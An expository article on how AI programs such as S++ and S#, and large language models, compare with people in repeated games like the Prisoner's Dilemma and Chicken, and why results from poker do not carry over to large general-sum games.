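# What human–AI comparisons in small repeated games show about large ones, and why poker results do not transfer

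## The question and the game theory it needs

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use repeated games as simple models of long relationships in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, two neighboring gas stations would both profit from high prices, but each has a reason to undercut the other.

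In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) had 58 people play four short repeated games with one another and with AI programs. They found that a program named S++ earned about as much with human partners as people earned with each other.

They cautioned that four games is a small number and that a full comparison would need a more systematic study of many more. How well people do in repeated games also depends heavily on circumstances, such as how the experimenter describes the game, how long players have to decide, and whether random noise interferes. They distinguished their result from the better-known one that programs could already compete with people at poker, a far larger game, because they thought the equilibria of games like poker "better support more traditional forms of game-theoretic reasoning". They said that building a program that learns quickly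 enough to compete with people in large repeated general-sum games, whatever kind of partner it plays with, remained an open problem.

The two successes in 2014 left a problem unsolved. The reader needs a few terms from game theory to see why, and to judge whether those successes are even good evidence about the problem.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

A stage game is a single game: some players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

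| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| Player 1 defects | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 1.00 by defecting and 0.60 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 0.20 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Player 1 therefore earns more by defecting whatever player 2 does, and the same reasoning applies to player 2. Yet if both defect, they earn 0.20 each, when they could have earned 0.60 each by cooperating. Any payoffs produce this dilemma if a player earns the most by defecting alone, less when both cooperate, less still when both defect, and the least by cooperating alone.

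Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Formally, a pair of strategies (s₁, s₂) is an equilibrium if u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(s₁′, s₂) for every alternative s₁′ available to player 1, where u₁ is player 1's payoff, and the same holds for player 2. When both defect, a player who switches to cooperating lowers their payoff from 0.20 to 0. When both cooperate, a player who switches to defecting raises their payoff from 0.60 to 1.00, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and here each would get more if both cooperated.

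Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round. John Nash commented on a draft of the report that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single game. He also described a strategy now known as GRIM, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. He noted that two players who both follow GRIM are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed end.

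Suppose the game has the payoffs above and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Two GRIM players earn 0.60 a round, for an expected total of 0.60/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once against GRIM gets 1.00 in the first round and at most 0.20 a round after that, for an expected total of at most 1.00 + 0.20δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 6.0 and defecting at most 2.8. The uncertain ending matters because in a round that both players know is the last, defecting cannot reduce later payoffs, so the reasoning for the single game applies again.

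Defecting in every round, whatever the partner does, remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating with a partner who always defects only loses money. (The partner is the other player, human or machine, friendly or hostile.) The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore has two equilibria, one worth three times as much per round as the other, and it has infinitely many others. A player who knows all of them still has to find out which one the partner is playing.

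### Zero-sum, general-sum and stochastic games

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-sum game as one in which the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of strategies, and calls every other game general-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the two payoffs add up to 1.20 when both players cooperate, 1.00 when one defects, and 0.40 when both defect. Because the total depends on what the players do, they can gain or lose together, which gives them something to bargain over.

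In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no common interests, since whatever one gains the other loses. But with three players, the payoffs can still sum to zero while two of them profit together at the third's expense, so those two have partial common interests.

Poker, like the game in the 2014 experiment, is played repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues give Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, as their example of a repeated game. Each hand is a stage game, and players adjust to what they saw in earlier hands. Some competitions for poker programs reset both players' chips before every hand, so that the same stage game recurs exactly. Heads-up poker (poker between two players) differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in its payoff structure and its size.

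A stochastic game models situations that do not fit into a single table of payoffs because what a player does now affects which choices come next. It has several states, each with its own actions and payoffs, and the players' joint action, possibly along with chance, determines which state follows. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), a follow-up to the 2014 study, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues used a stochastic game called the Block Game. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. The state is which blocks each player holds and which remain.

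*Cooperating with Machines* (2017), the preprint of that study by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, gives some of the possible results of the Block Game. The players can settle for 18 points each, or one can take the best set for 40 points while the other gets 10. If they swap those roles each round, they average 25 each. If one player takes a block that the partner needs and the partner retaliates, both end up with invalid sets. The game is general-sum, and the higher-scoring fair arrangement requires one player to accept 10 points now in the expectation of 40 in the next round.

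In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, but researchers use the term for both a learning method and a test. Zhang and colleagues use it for learning, in which a program improves by playing current or past versions of itself, as programs for Go and poker have done. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues test a program by putting two copies into a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and seeing whether the pair ends up near 0.60 or 0.20 a round. Doing well in such a test is weak evidence of how a program will do with other partners. Crandall and colleagues report that S++ established cooperation with its own copies but did not do so consistently with people.

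### Size against payoff structure

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, measured poker's size by counting game states, meaning all the possible sequences of deals and bets as seen by an onlooker who can see every card. Heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of bets, has about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet almost any whole-dollar amount up to everything they have. The version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, with $20,000 for each player, has about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states. Johanson puts chess at about 10⁴⁷.

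A player cannot see the opponent's cards, so many of these states look the same to that player. Even after grouping the states that look alike, Johanson finds about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points in the limit game, and a complete strategy has to specify what to do at each one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player makes one decision between two actions.

The sensible way to compare the sizes of games is by what the players face in a single round. A small game is one whose round fits in a payoff table of a few cells. A large game has so many states, moves or players that nobody could list the strategies. If we counted the possible histories of a whole match instead, no repeated game would be small. Fifty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 4⁵⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰, which is far more than the number of states in a hand of limit hold'em. But comparing a whole match with one hand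 is unfair, since a poker match also consists of many hands, and a strategy like GRIM can ignore nearly everything in the Prisoner's Dilemma histories.

With size on one side and payoff structure on the other, the evidence falls out as follows.

| | Two-player zero-sum | General-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Rock-paper-scissors and the like; not in dispute | The human–machine experiments, such as those of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and Crandall and colleagues |
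| Large | Heads-up hold'em, with 10¹⁷ states (limit) to 10¹⁶⁴ (no-limit) by Johanson's count | The disputed case: large repeated games in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide |

The Block Game has more structure than a four-cell table, but with nine blocks and two players it is still much closer to the top of the right-hand column than the bottom. Crandall and colleagues studied people's partnerships with their program in five games, each with two players and no hidden information. They listed games with more players and games with hidden information as future work. The bottom right-hand cell matters because many practical uses of AI would fall there. Crandall and colleagues mention driverless cars and automated trading, where a machine acts for one person among others who want partly different things.

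One might try to draw conclusions about that cell in two ways. The first is to argue down the right-hand column that because a program earned as much as people in a few small general-sum games, programs can do the same in many such games, and in large ones. The second is to argue along the bottom row that because programs have beaten professionals at an enormous zero-sum game, they should also be able to succeed at an enormous general-sum one.

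Results from poker and the Prisoner's Dilemma do not together show that AI can match people in large general-sum games. Poker seems to show that size is no obstacle, and the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to show that mixed interests are no obstacle, but combining these results works only if the two difficulties are independent. The method that handles size would have to work when payoffs don't sum to zero, and the method that handles mixed interests would have to work without a small payoff table. Neither a poker match nor a four-cell experiment tests that. AI may still be able to match people in large general-sum games, but the case for it needs evidence from such games.

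### What "matches humans" can mean

Saying that a program matches people in a game can mean that it earns as much as they do, makes similar choices, or reasons in a similar way. It is easier than one might expect for a program to match people in one of these ways but not the others.

The 2014 study claims that its program earns as much as people do, which is the ordinary standard in this field. Crandall and colleagues say that a player's success in a repeated game is ultimately the sum of its payoffs. But this standard depends on the partner and on how well people happen to do. If two people often fail to cooperate, a program can equal them by failing about as often. This is a concern with S#, a version of S++ that Crandall and colleagues equipped to exchange simple messages with its partner. The later study *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish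 cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them.

Players choose alike if they make the same moves in the same circumstances, but two players can earn the same amount without choosing alike. A player who cooperates in every round with a partner who does the same averages 0.60. A player who defects in every round against a partner who cooperates every other round alternates between 1.00 and 0.20, which also averages 0.60.

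S# also made different choices from people. Once both players were cooperating, S# seldom stopped, whereas many people did and almost always did worse as a result. S# sent more threats and more expressions of hate than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, many participants could not tell whether their partner was S# or a person. It is evidently easier to pass for human over a few dozen rounds than to choose as humans do.

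Crandall and colleagues do not claim that S# reasons like a human, that is, that it arrives at its choices in the same way. In the 2017 preprint they contrast the heavy search and random exploration of AI with the intuition, cultural norms and emotional signals on which human cooperation seems to depend. S# worked without what they call higher-order theories of mind, which are beliefs about what the partner believes about oneself. It computes a set of strategies from the description of the game, drops those whose potential payoff is too low, and selects from the rest.

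Only earnings matter when a contest is about one particular game, but they may not be enough when the contest serves as evidence about other games. Someone who does well in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma probably relies on habits they also use when haggling over a car or sharing an office, so the result is weak evidence about how they would do in those situations. If a program earns the same amount by a different method, we can't make the same inference until someone has tried that method on a larger game.

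## Programs that matched people in a few repeated games

Jacob Crandall, one of the researchers behind the 2014 experiment, had designed S++ to learn quickly. Many programs for repeated games learned by trial and error and needed thousands of rounds to play well, even in the simplest games, which is more than people will play in a laboratory. S++ works out a set of strategies before the first round, so during play it only has to learn which of them suits its partner (Crandall, 2014, *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*).

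### How S++ works

S++ starts from the payoff table, including the partner's payoffs. It computes a list of compromises, each of which is either one combination of moves repeated in every round or two combinations played alternately. Crandall left out longer cycles because many partners would fail to recognize them in a match of a few dozen rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier has six compromises:

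| Compromise | S++ earns per round | Partner earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Partner always cooperates, S++ cooperates every other round | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Both always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The two take turns defecting alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both cooperate, then both defect, and so on | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| S++ always cooperates, partner cooperates every other round | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Both always defect | 0.20 | 0.20 |

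Crandall calls the strategies that S++ chooses among "experts". Each compromise has a follower, which just plays S++'s part. All but the two lopsided compromises also have a leader, which plays the same part but punishes a partner who profits by departing from the compromise. Of the two remaining experts, one plays the best response to the partner's habits so far, and the other secures the maximin payoff, the most a player can guarantee whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this payoff is 0.20, which a player can guarantee by always defecting.

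A leader punishes a partner only long enough to make the defection unprofitable. Suppose the leader offers mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 1.00 instead of 0.60. The leader adds a margin of 0.10 to that gain of 0.40 and defects until the partner has lost at least 0.50. If the partner keeps defecting too, it earns 0.20 per round, which is 0.40 less than it would from cooperation. The leader therefore cooperates again after two rounds of punishment, whereas GRIM would never do so. Over the three rounds, the partner has earned 1.40 instead of the 1.80 it would have earned by cooperating.

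During play, S++ repeats a short cycle that starts with estimating each expert's potential, the average payoff the expert could bring if things went well. A leader's potential is what S++ would earn if the partner responded in the partner's own best interest. A follower's potential is the value of its compromise if the partner seems to be playing the other part, and zero otherwise.

S++ then compares these potentials with its aspiration level, a running figure for the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. This figure starts at the highest potential of any expert. S++ drops the experts whose potential is below the aspiration level, selects one of the rest, and follows it for several rounds. Finally, it updates the aspiration level and begins the cycle again. Crandall and colleagues give the update as

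α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

where α(t) is the aspiration level at round t, m is the number of rounds for which S++ followed the expert, and R is its average payoff in those rounds. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the level moves. Crandall set it to 0.99 in his original tests.

Suppose the aspiration level is 0.64 and the partner has been defecting. No expert has a potential that high, so S++ falls back on the best-response expert, which defects as well. After ten rounds at 0.20 each, the new level is

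0.99¹⁰ × 0.64 + (1 − 0.99¹⁰) × 0.20 ≈ 0.904 × 0.64 + 0.096 × 0.20 ≈ 0.598.

The leader that offers mutual cooperation has a potential of 0.60, so it now qualifies. If S++ selects it and the partner cooperates, S++ earns 0.60 a round. The aspiration level then rises gradually toward 0.60 without passing it, so the expert continues to qualify. S++'s selection rule favors keeping an expert that earns a satisfactory payoff, so a pair that has started to cooperate will usually continue.

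Dropping experts also makes S++ easier to play with. Crandall observed that programs without this step spend the early rounds trying one poor strategy after another. Their behavior looks incoherent, and a partner who is also trying to learn can't find anything to coordinate with. He tested S++ with twelve other programs in ten games. After 1,000 rounds, its average payoff was within 0.05 of what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start, on a scale from 0 to 1.

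S++ has a safeguard against bad partners, but it takes effect too late to matter in matches with people. In Crandall's implementation, the program switches to the maximin strategy once its total earnings fall more than 100 points below what that strategy guarantees. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the program can fall behind by at most 0.20 points a round, so the switch cannot happen in the first 500 rounds.

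### The 2014 experiment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues needed programs that could learn within the hundred or so rounds a person might put up with. They had each of eight learning programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Five still averaged payoffs between 0.40 and 0.45 well after round 100, about what players earn by choosing at random. Two settled on mutual defection within 100 rounds, and only S++ reached mutual cooperation in that time.

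The experiment included S++ and one of the two quick defectors, chosen to represent older methods. This second program uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning. It predicts the partner's next move from the moves in the previous round and computes the best reply, but occasionally moves at random to explore.

The experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In Chicken, each player can yield or hold out:

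| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.33, 1.00 |
| Player 1 holds out | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Each player wants to hold out while the other yields, but both get nothing if both hold out. When the game is repeated, both players can do well by yielding, as long as each expects the other to punish holding out.

Shapley's game resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. Its only equilibrium in a single round is to choose at random, which gives each player 1/3 on average. Two players who take turns winning avoid ties and average 1/2 each. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues designed the last game, Chaos, so that the right move would not be obvious. It has more possible strategies than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its payoffs differ between the two players.

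The 58 participants came from a university campus, and almost all were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each played all four games on a computer that showed both players' payoffs and, after every round, the partner's move. Participants did not know whether a partner was a person or a program. They earned between $5 and $15, in proportion to their payoffs. Each match lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and participants did not know when it would end. The analysis covers the first 50 rounds.

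Participants could be paired with each other or with one of three programs: S++, the model-based learner, or a program similar to tit-for-tat, which repeats its partner's last move. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues included the last as a control and left it out of their main results. They mention that it did very well in some situations and very badly in others, and worse than S++ overall. If each participant met a different kind of partner in each game, as the description suggests, each game had about fifteen matches between a person and S++ and about seven between two people.

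With each kind of partner, S++ did at least as well overall as people did:

| Partner | Earnings of S++ compared with people's | Earnings of the model-based learner compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| A person | About the same | Lower |
| S++ | Higher in all four games | Lower |
| Model-based learner | Usually higher, but varying by game | Lower |

Two copies of S++ playing each other earned more than two people playing each other in every game except Chicken. The copies' payoffs rose during a match as they learned to coordinate. People's payoffs did not consistently rise, and many pairs never found a compromise that would have given both players more.

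Chicken was the exception because each copy of S++ began by holding out to make the other yield. Both stopped only after this had failed for some time, and in some matches they were still not both yielding by round 50. Their average payoff eventually matched or exceeded people's, but they had lost a good deal in the early rounds.

The update formula may explain why it took them so long. The most S++ can earn in Chicken is 1.00 a round, so its aspiration level starts there, and an expert worth 0.84 does not qualify until the level has fallen that far. With λ at 0.99, this takes 18 rounds if both copies hold out every time and earn nothing, and 39 if they earn 0.50 on average. A slowly falling aspiration level is useful with a partner who will eventually give in, but if both players keep holding out, the fall can use up much of a 50-round match.

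### How high a standard people set

The 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues helps in interpreting the programs' tie with people because it first compared 25 programs with one another, in far more games than people could be asked to play. A player can rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game in 24 ways without ties, so there are 576 possible pairs of rankings for two players. Swapping the order of the rows or columns does not change the game, which leaves 144 distinct games.

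Crandall and colleagues ran the programs in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds and ranked them on six measures, including average payoff, worst result, and survival in a simulated population where successful programs multiply. S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. Its average rank was 1.2, compared with 3.7 for the runner-up. Bully, which always plays for a compromise that favors itself, came first on some measures but twentieth on another. Strategies related to tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but not across the full set of games. Programs that minimize regret, the approach behind the champion poker programs, also ranked poorly.

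Both parts of S++'s design contributed to its lead. A version with simpler experts averaged a rank of 6.1, and one that kept experts below the aspiration level averaged 6.4.

But S++ did much worse with people. In the 2018 study's first experiment with people, which had the same basic design as the 2014 one, S++ and a model-based learner each played people in four games of at least 50 rounds. S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

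Crandall and colleagues defined mutual cooperation in any game as the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their maximin payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player's maximin payoff is 0.20, so mutual cooperation scores (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.16. Taking turns to defect alone scores (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09. In their last experiment, the correlation between how often a player reached the Nash bargaining solution and how much the player earned was 0.91.

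People did not consistently cooperate with each other in these games either. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues write that S++ cooperated with people as often as people cooperated with each other. So S++ matched people partly because people did badly. A pair that cooperates in 30 percent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects together in the rest averages 0.32 a round, little more than half of the 0.60 it could have earned by always cooperating.

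The model-based learner earned less than people did with every kind of partner, so not just any program could match them. But S++'s tie with people is weak evidence of how it would compare if they were playing well. Strangers who cannot talk and don't know whether they are facing a person are poorly placed to cooperate. If people had some way to do better, S++ would also have to improve to keep up.

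### S#, which can talk

Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ struggled with people because it could not send or respond to signals. Earlier research had found that people cooperate more in repeated games when they can use cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. They therefore built S#, which plays exactly like S++ when players cannot talk. When talk is possible, each player can send messages from a fixed menu at the start of each round, before seeing what the other has sent.

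Most learning programs would have little to put in such messages, because their internal workings are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person. S++ is unusual because each of its experts follows a simple policy, such as offering a fair deal and punishing anyone who breaks it, so Crandall and colleagues could attach a message to each event in an expert's plan. A leader first proposes a fair deal and threatens to punish a refusal. It then praises a partner who complies and complains about one who does not. If the partner has profited by deviating, the program announces a punishment, expresses pleasure while carrying it out, and then declares the partner forgiven. The messages are nearly the same in every game because they refer to fairness, punishment and forgiveness rather than specific payoffs.

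When the partner proposes a plan that could meet S#'s aspiration level, S# considers only the experts whose plans agree with the proposal. If none qualifies, S# selects an expert as S++ would. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to a partner's proposals the more often the partner breaks them. S# also stops sending messages to a partner who repeatedly ignores them, partly because revealing its plans could help that partner exploit it.

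Crandall and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 220 human participants and 472 repeated games. In the last one, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game called the Alternator Game, with each other and with the program S#. The computer hid who the partner was, and only some participants could send messages.

People did not often cooperate with each other or with S# without messages, but the share of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled for both kinds of pair when players could exchange messages. Participants who could do so rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages, with no statistically significant differences.

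This is better evidence than the earlier tie, because talking made people much better at cooperating with each other and S# still matched them. A program limited to S++'s silent play would presumably have fallen behind, since people and S# cooperated only half as often when they could not talk. The comparison still somewhat favors the program, because Crandall and colleagues limited people to the messages that S# could use. Two people who can say whatever they like might do better, and the experiment did not test whether S# could match them.

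Two copies of S# cooperated far more consistently than two people did, or than a person paired with S#. Even without messages, two copies cooperated about as often as two people who could talk.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap between people and S# to two human habits. People tended to abandon cooperation that was working, which is the lack of loyalty mentioned earlier. They were also dishonest, in that a sizable share of participants said they would do one thing and then did another. S# typically carried out the plans it proposed, because its messages come from the plan it is already following.

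Crandall and colleagues estimated that two people would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# if both had behaved like S# in these two respects. The estimate comes from recorded matches and assumes that nothing else about the players' behavior would have changed. In a real match, a player whose partner had never broken a promise might have become more trusting, or might have seen an opportunity to take advantage. Still, the estimate suggests that S# had an advantage over people mainly because it kept to an arrangement once it had one, not because it calculated further ahead.

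### Why the researchers expect the results to carry over

Crandall and colleagues tested S# or an early version of it with people in five games. One was the Block Game, in which the early version could send messages but not respond to those it received. They write that their results give them "some confidence that these results will generalize to other scenarios". In the preprint, they had written "many other scenarios".

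They chose the five games to represent different classes of game, and this choice is part of their argument. The classes come from a scheme that arranges the 144 two-by-two games by how the players rank the outcomes. A program that succeeds in a typical member of each class may well succeed in the other members too.

But two games with identical rankings can still present people with very different temptations. If the lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above earned 0.65 instead of 1.00, the ranking would be the same, but two players using GRIM would need only an 11 percent chance of another round to sustain cooperation, instead of 50 percent. Success in one of these games would not guarantee success in the other.

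They also point to S++'s results with other programs in all the classes of two-by-two games and some stochastic games. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, Crandall (2015) reduced the enormous number of possible strategies in a two-player stochastic game to a handful of experts and tested the resulting program against others in three such games.

The reduction is possible because S++ can find compromises without a small payoff table. It treats the two players as a single decision-maker that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, ωr₁ + (1 − ω)r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the payoffs to S++ and its partner and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with equal weights, mutual cooperation is the best outcome because it scores 0.60, while a lone defection scores 0.50. With ω at 0.9, the best outcome is for S++ to defect alone, which scores 0.90.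 By trying several weights, S++ gets a range of compromises from generous to selfish.

The same method works when a round consists of many moves. Crandall and colleagues applied it to a simulated power network in which two players have to share energy, and found a range of compromises similar to the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The details of the two games have little in common, but in both, S++ has to learn which compromise its partner will accept. S#'s messages also carry over, because a phrase like "I get the higher payoff" makes sense in either game.

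This is a good reason to think S++ and S# can be made to run in games their designers did not have in mind, but a weaker reason to think they will do well with people in those games. S++ was already the best of 25 programs across the two-by-two games, but it did not cooperate much with people until its designers gave it the ability to talk.

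## Language models in the same kinds of games

S++ computes its strategies from a formal description of the game, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needs only a description in words. After each round, the researcher adds the result to the description and asks the model for its next move. Researchers can therefore test one model in any game they can describe. When they have repeated the comparison with people using language models, the results have depended on the game, the model, and details of the match such as whether the players know when it will end.

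### GPT-4 held grudges and did not take turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested five models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played one another and copies of themselves in a wide range of two-by-two games, for 1,224 matches of ten rounds each. A model's score was its earnings divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted purely in its interest. GPT-4 scored highest overall. It scored 0.99 in games where one outcome suits both players, 0.87 in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.80 in games where both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

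Akata and colleagues looked closely at one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to see how models earned high scores in it. Mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5 each, while a lone defector got 10 and the partner nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating and continued for as long as its partner did, including for all ten rounds with a copy of itself. If its partner defected even once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the match, a strategy called GRIM.

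One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine of those rounds and scored 90 points. If it had cooperated in them, it would have scored 72. Defecting scored higher only because this partner never retaliated. If the partner had defected in return, both players would have scored 5 points a round instead of the 8 they would get from mutual cooperation.

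Not all of Akata and colleagues' results fit their description of GPT-4 as selfish. Against a partner who always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated and earned 80 points, when it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. It also didn't defect in the last round, although it had been told which round was last and its partner could no longer retaliate.

GPT-4 still kept defecting after the other player defected when the researchers changed the names of the options, the currency and the cover story. It stopped doing this when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When they instead told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

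GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the first gets 10 points and the second 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns between football and ballet. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) points out that turn-taking is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because a player who departs from it in any round gets nothing in that round.

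Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play against a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its favorite every time, so the players matched in only half the rounds. It earned 50 points, but matching the program's alternation would have earned it 85.

GPT-4 failed to alternate even though it correctly predicted the partner's next move from round 5 onward when the researchers asked it to. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate, matching the program in 80 percent of rounds. Social reasoning means both working out what a partner will do and adjusting to it, and GPT-4 adjusted only when the prompt had it predict first.

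In the last experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of each game with GPT-4, some with the plain version and others with the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched more often and earned more with the version that predicted first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly but people's earnings did not. Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was a person. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the partners as strategies that the researchers had computed from GPT-4 beforehand. This should make little difference if GPT-4 always gave its most likely answer, as it did in the matches between models. A more serious limitation is that no two people played each other, so the experiment shows that changing the prompt made GPT-4 a better partner, but not whether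 it was as good a partner as a person.

### Newer models

Later models are much better at finding patterns in an opponent's moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used an existing dataset of 411 people playing 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. They had language models play the same programs with the same payoffs and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse than people and got worse as matches went on. In an earlier study of a similar game, which Wang and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

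This comparison is fair, but it tests only one skill. A win earned 3 points, a loss lost 1 and a tie earned none, so two players who took turns winning would have averaged 1 point a round, compared with two thirds of a point for random play. Players therefore had a reason to bargain, but they could not bargain with these programs, which only followed fixed rules for choosing a move.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games to see how they behave when there is more to bargain over. The models had similar success rates in the coordination games, between 62 and 85 percent, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are good at coordinating. One of the six games in this group is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them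 to differ.

In the cooperation games, which include several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models ranged from 1.5 percent cooperation to 71.5 percent. Three of them show how different their habits were:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
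| In the last of ten rounds | 56.9% | 0% | Under 2.7% |

The overall cooperation rates are not strictly comparable, because how much a player cooperates depends on its partner. The most advanced models played only scripted partners such as tit-for-tat, in one match per combination, while the cheaper models also played one another. The rates after a partner has cooperated are a better guide, and they differ just as widely.

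None of these figures measures how well a model plays, because a strategy's score depends on the partner. In Affonso's basic Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates scores 30, one who defects only in the last round scores 32, and one who always defects scores 14. With a partner who always cooperates, they score 30, 32 and 50. Always defecting, as GPT-5 Nano tends to do, is therefore the worst of these three strategies with tit-for-tat and the best with a partner who always cooperates.

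Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model generations. Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso treats OpenAI's decline as a trend across generations, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so the decline may be limited to small models. Descriptions of a company's models also go out of date quickly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts "the ever-trusting OpenAI" with "the calculating Gemini", but within a year Gemini 3 Flash was cooperating far more than GPT-5 Mini.

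*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models behave differently from one another at the end of a match. In the last round of a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the behavior of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 ranged from continued cooperation to consistent defection.

They also used a game in which cooperating pays a player more whatever the partner does, so a player who understands the payoffs should always cooperate. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not do so reliably, but the newer models almost always did. The newer models' disagreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore unlikely to come from misreading the payoffs.

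### Human figures from other experiments

Affonso places people near the middle of the models' range, at about 37 percent cooperation. But that figure comes from other researchers' experiments, in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, while the models played ten rounds and knew there would be ten. His figure for people in the last round, 10 to 20 percent, comes from other studies of repeated games, which used their own payoffs and instructions.

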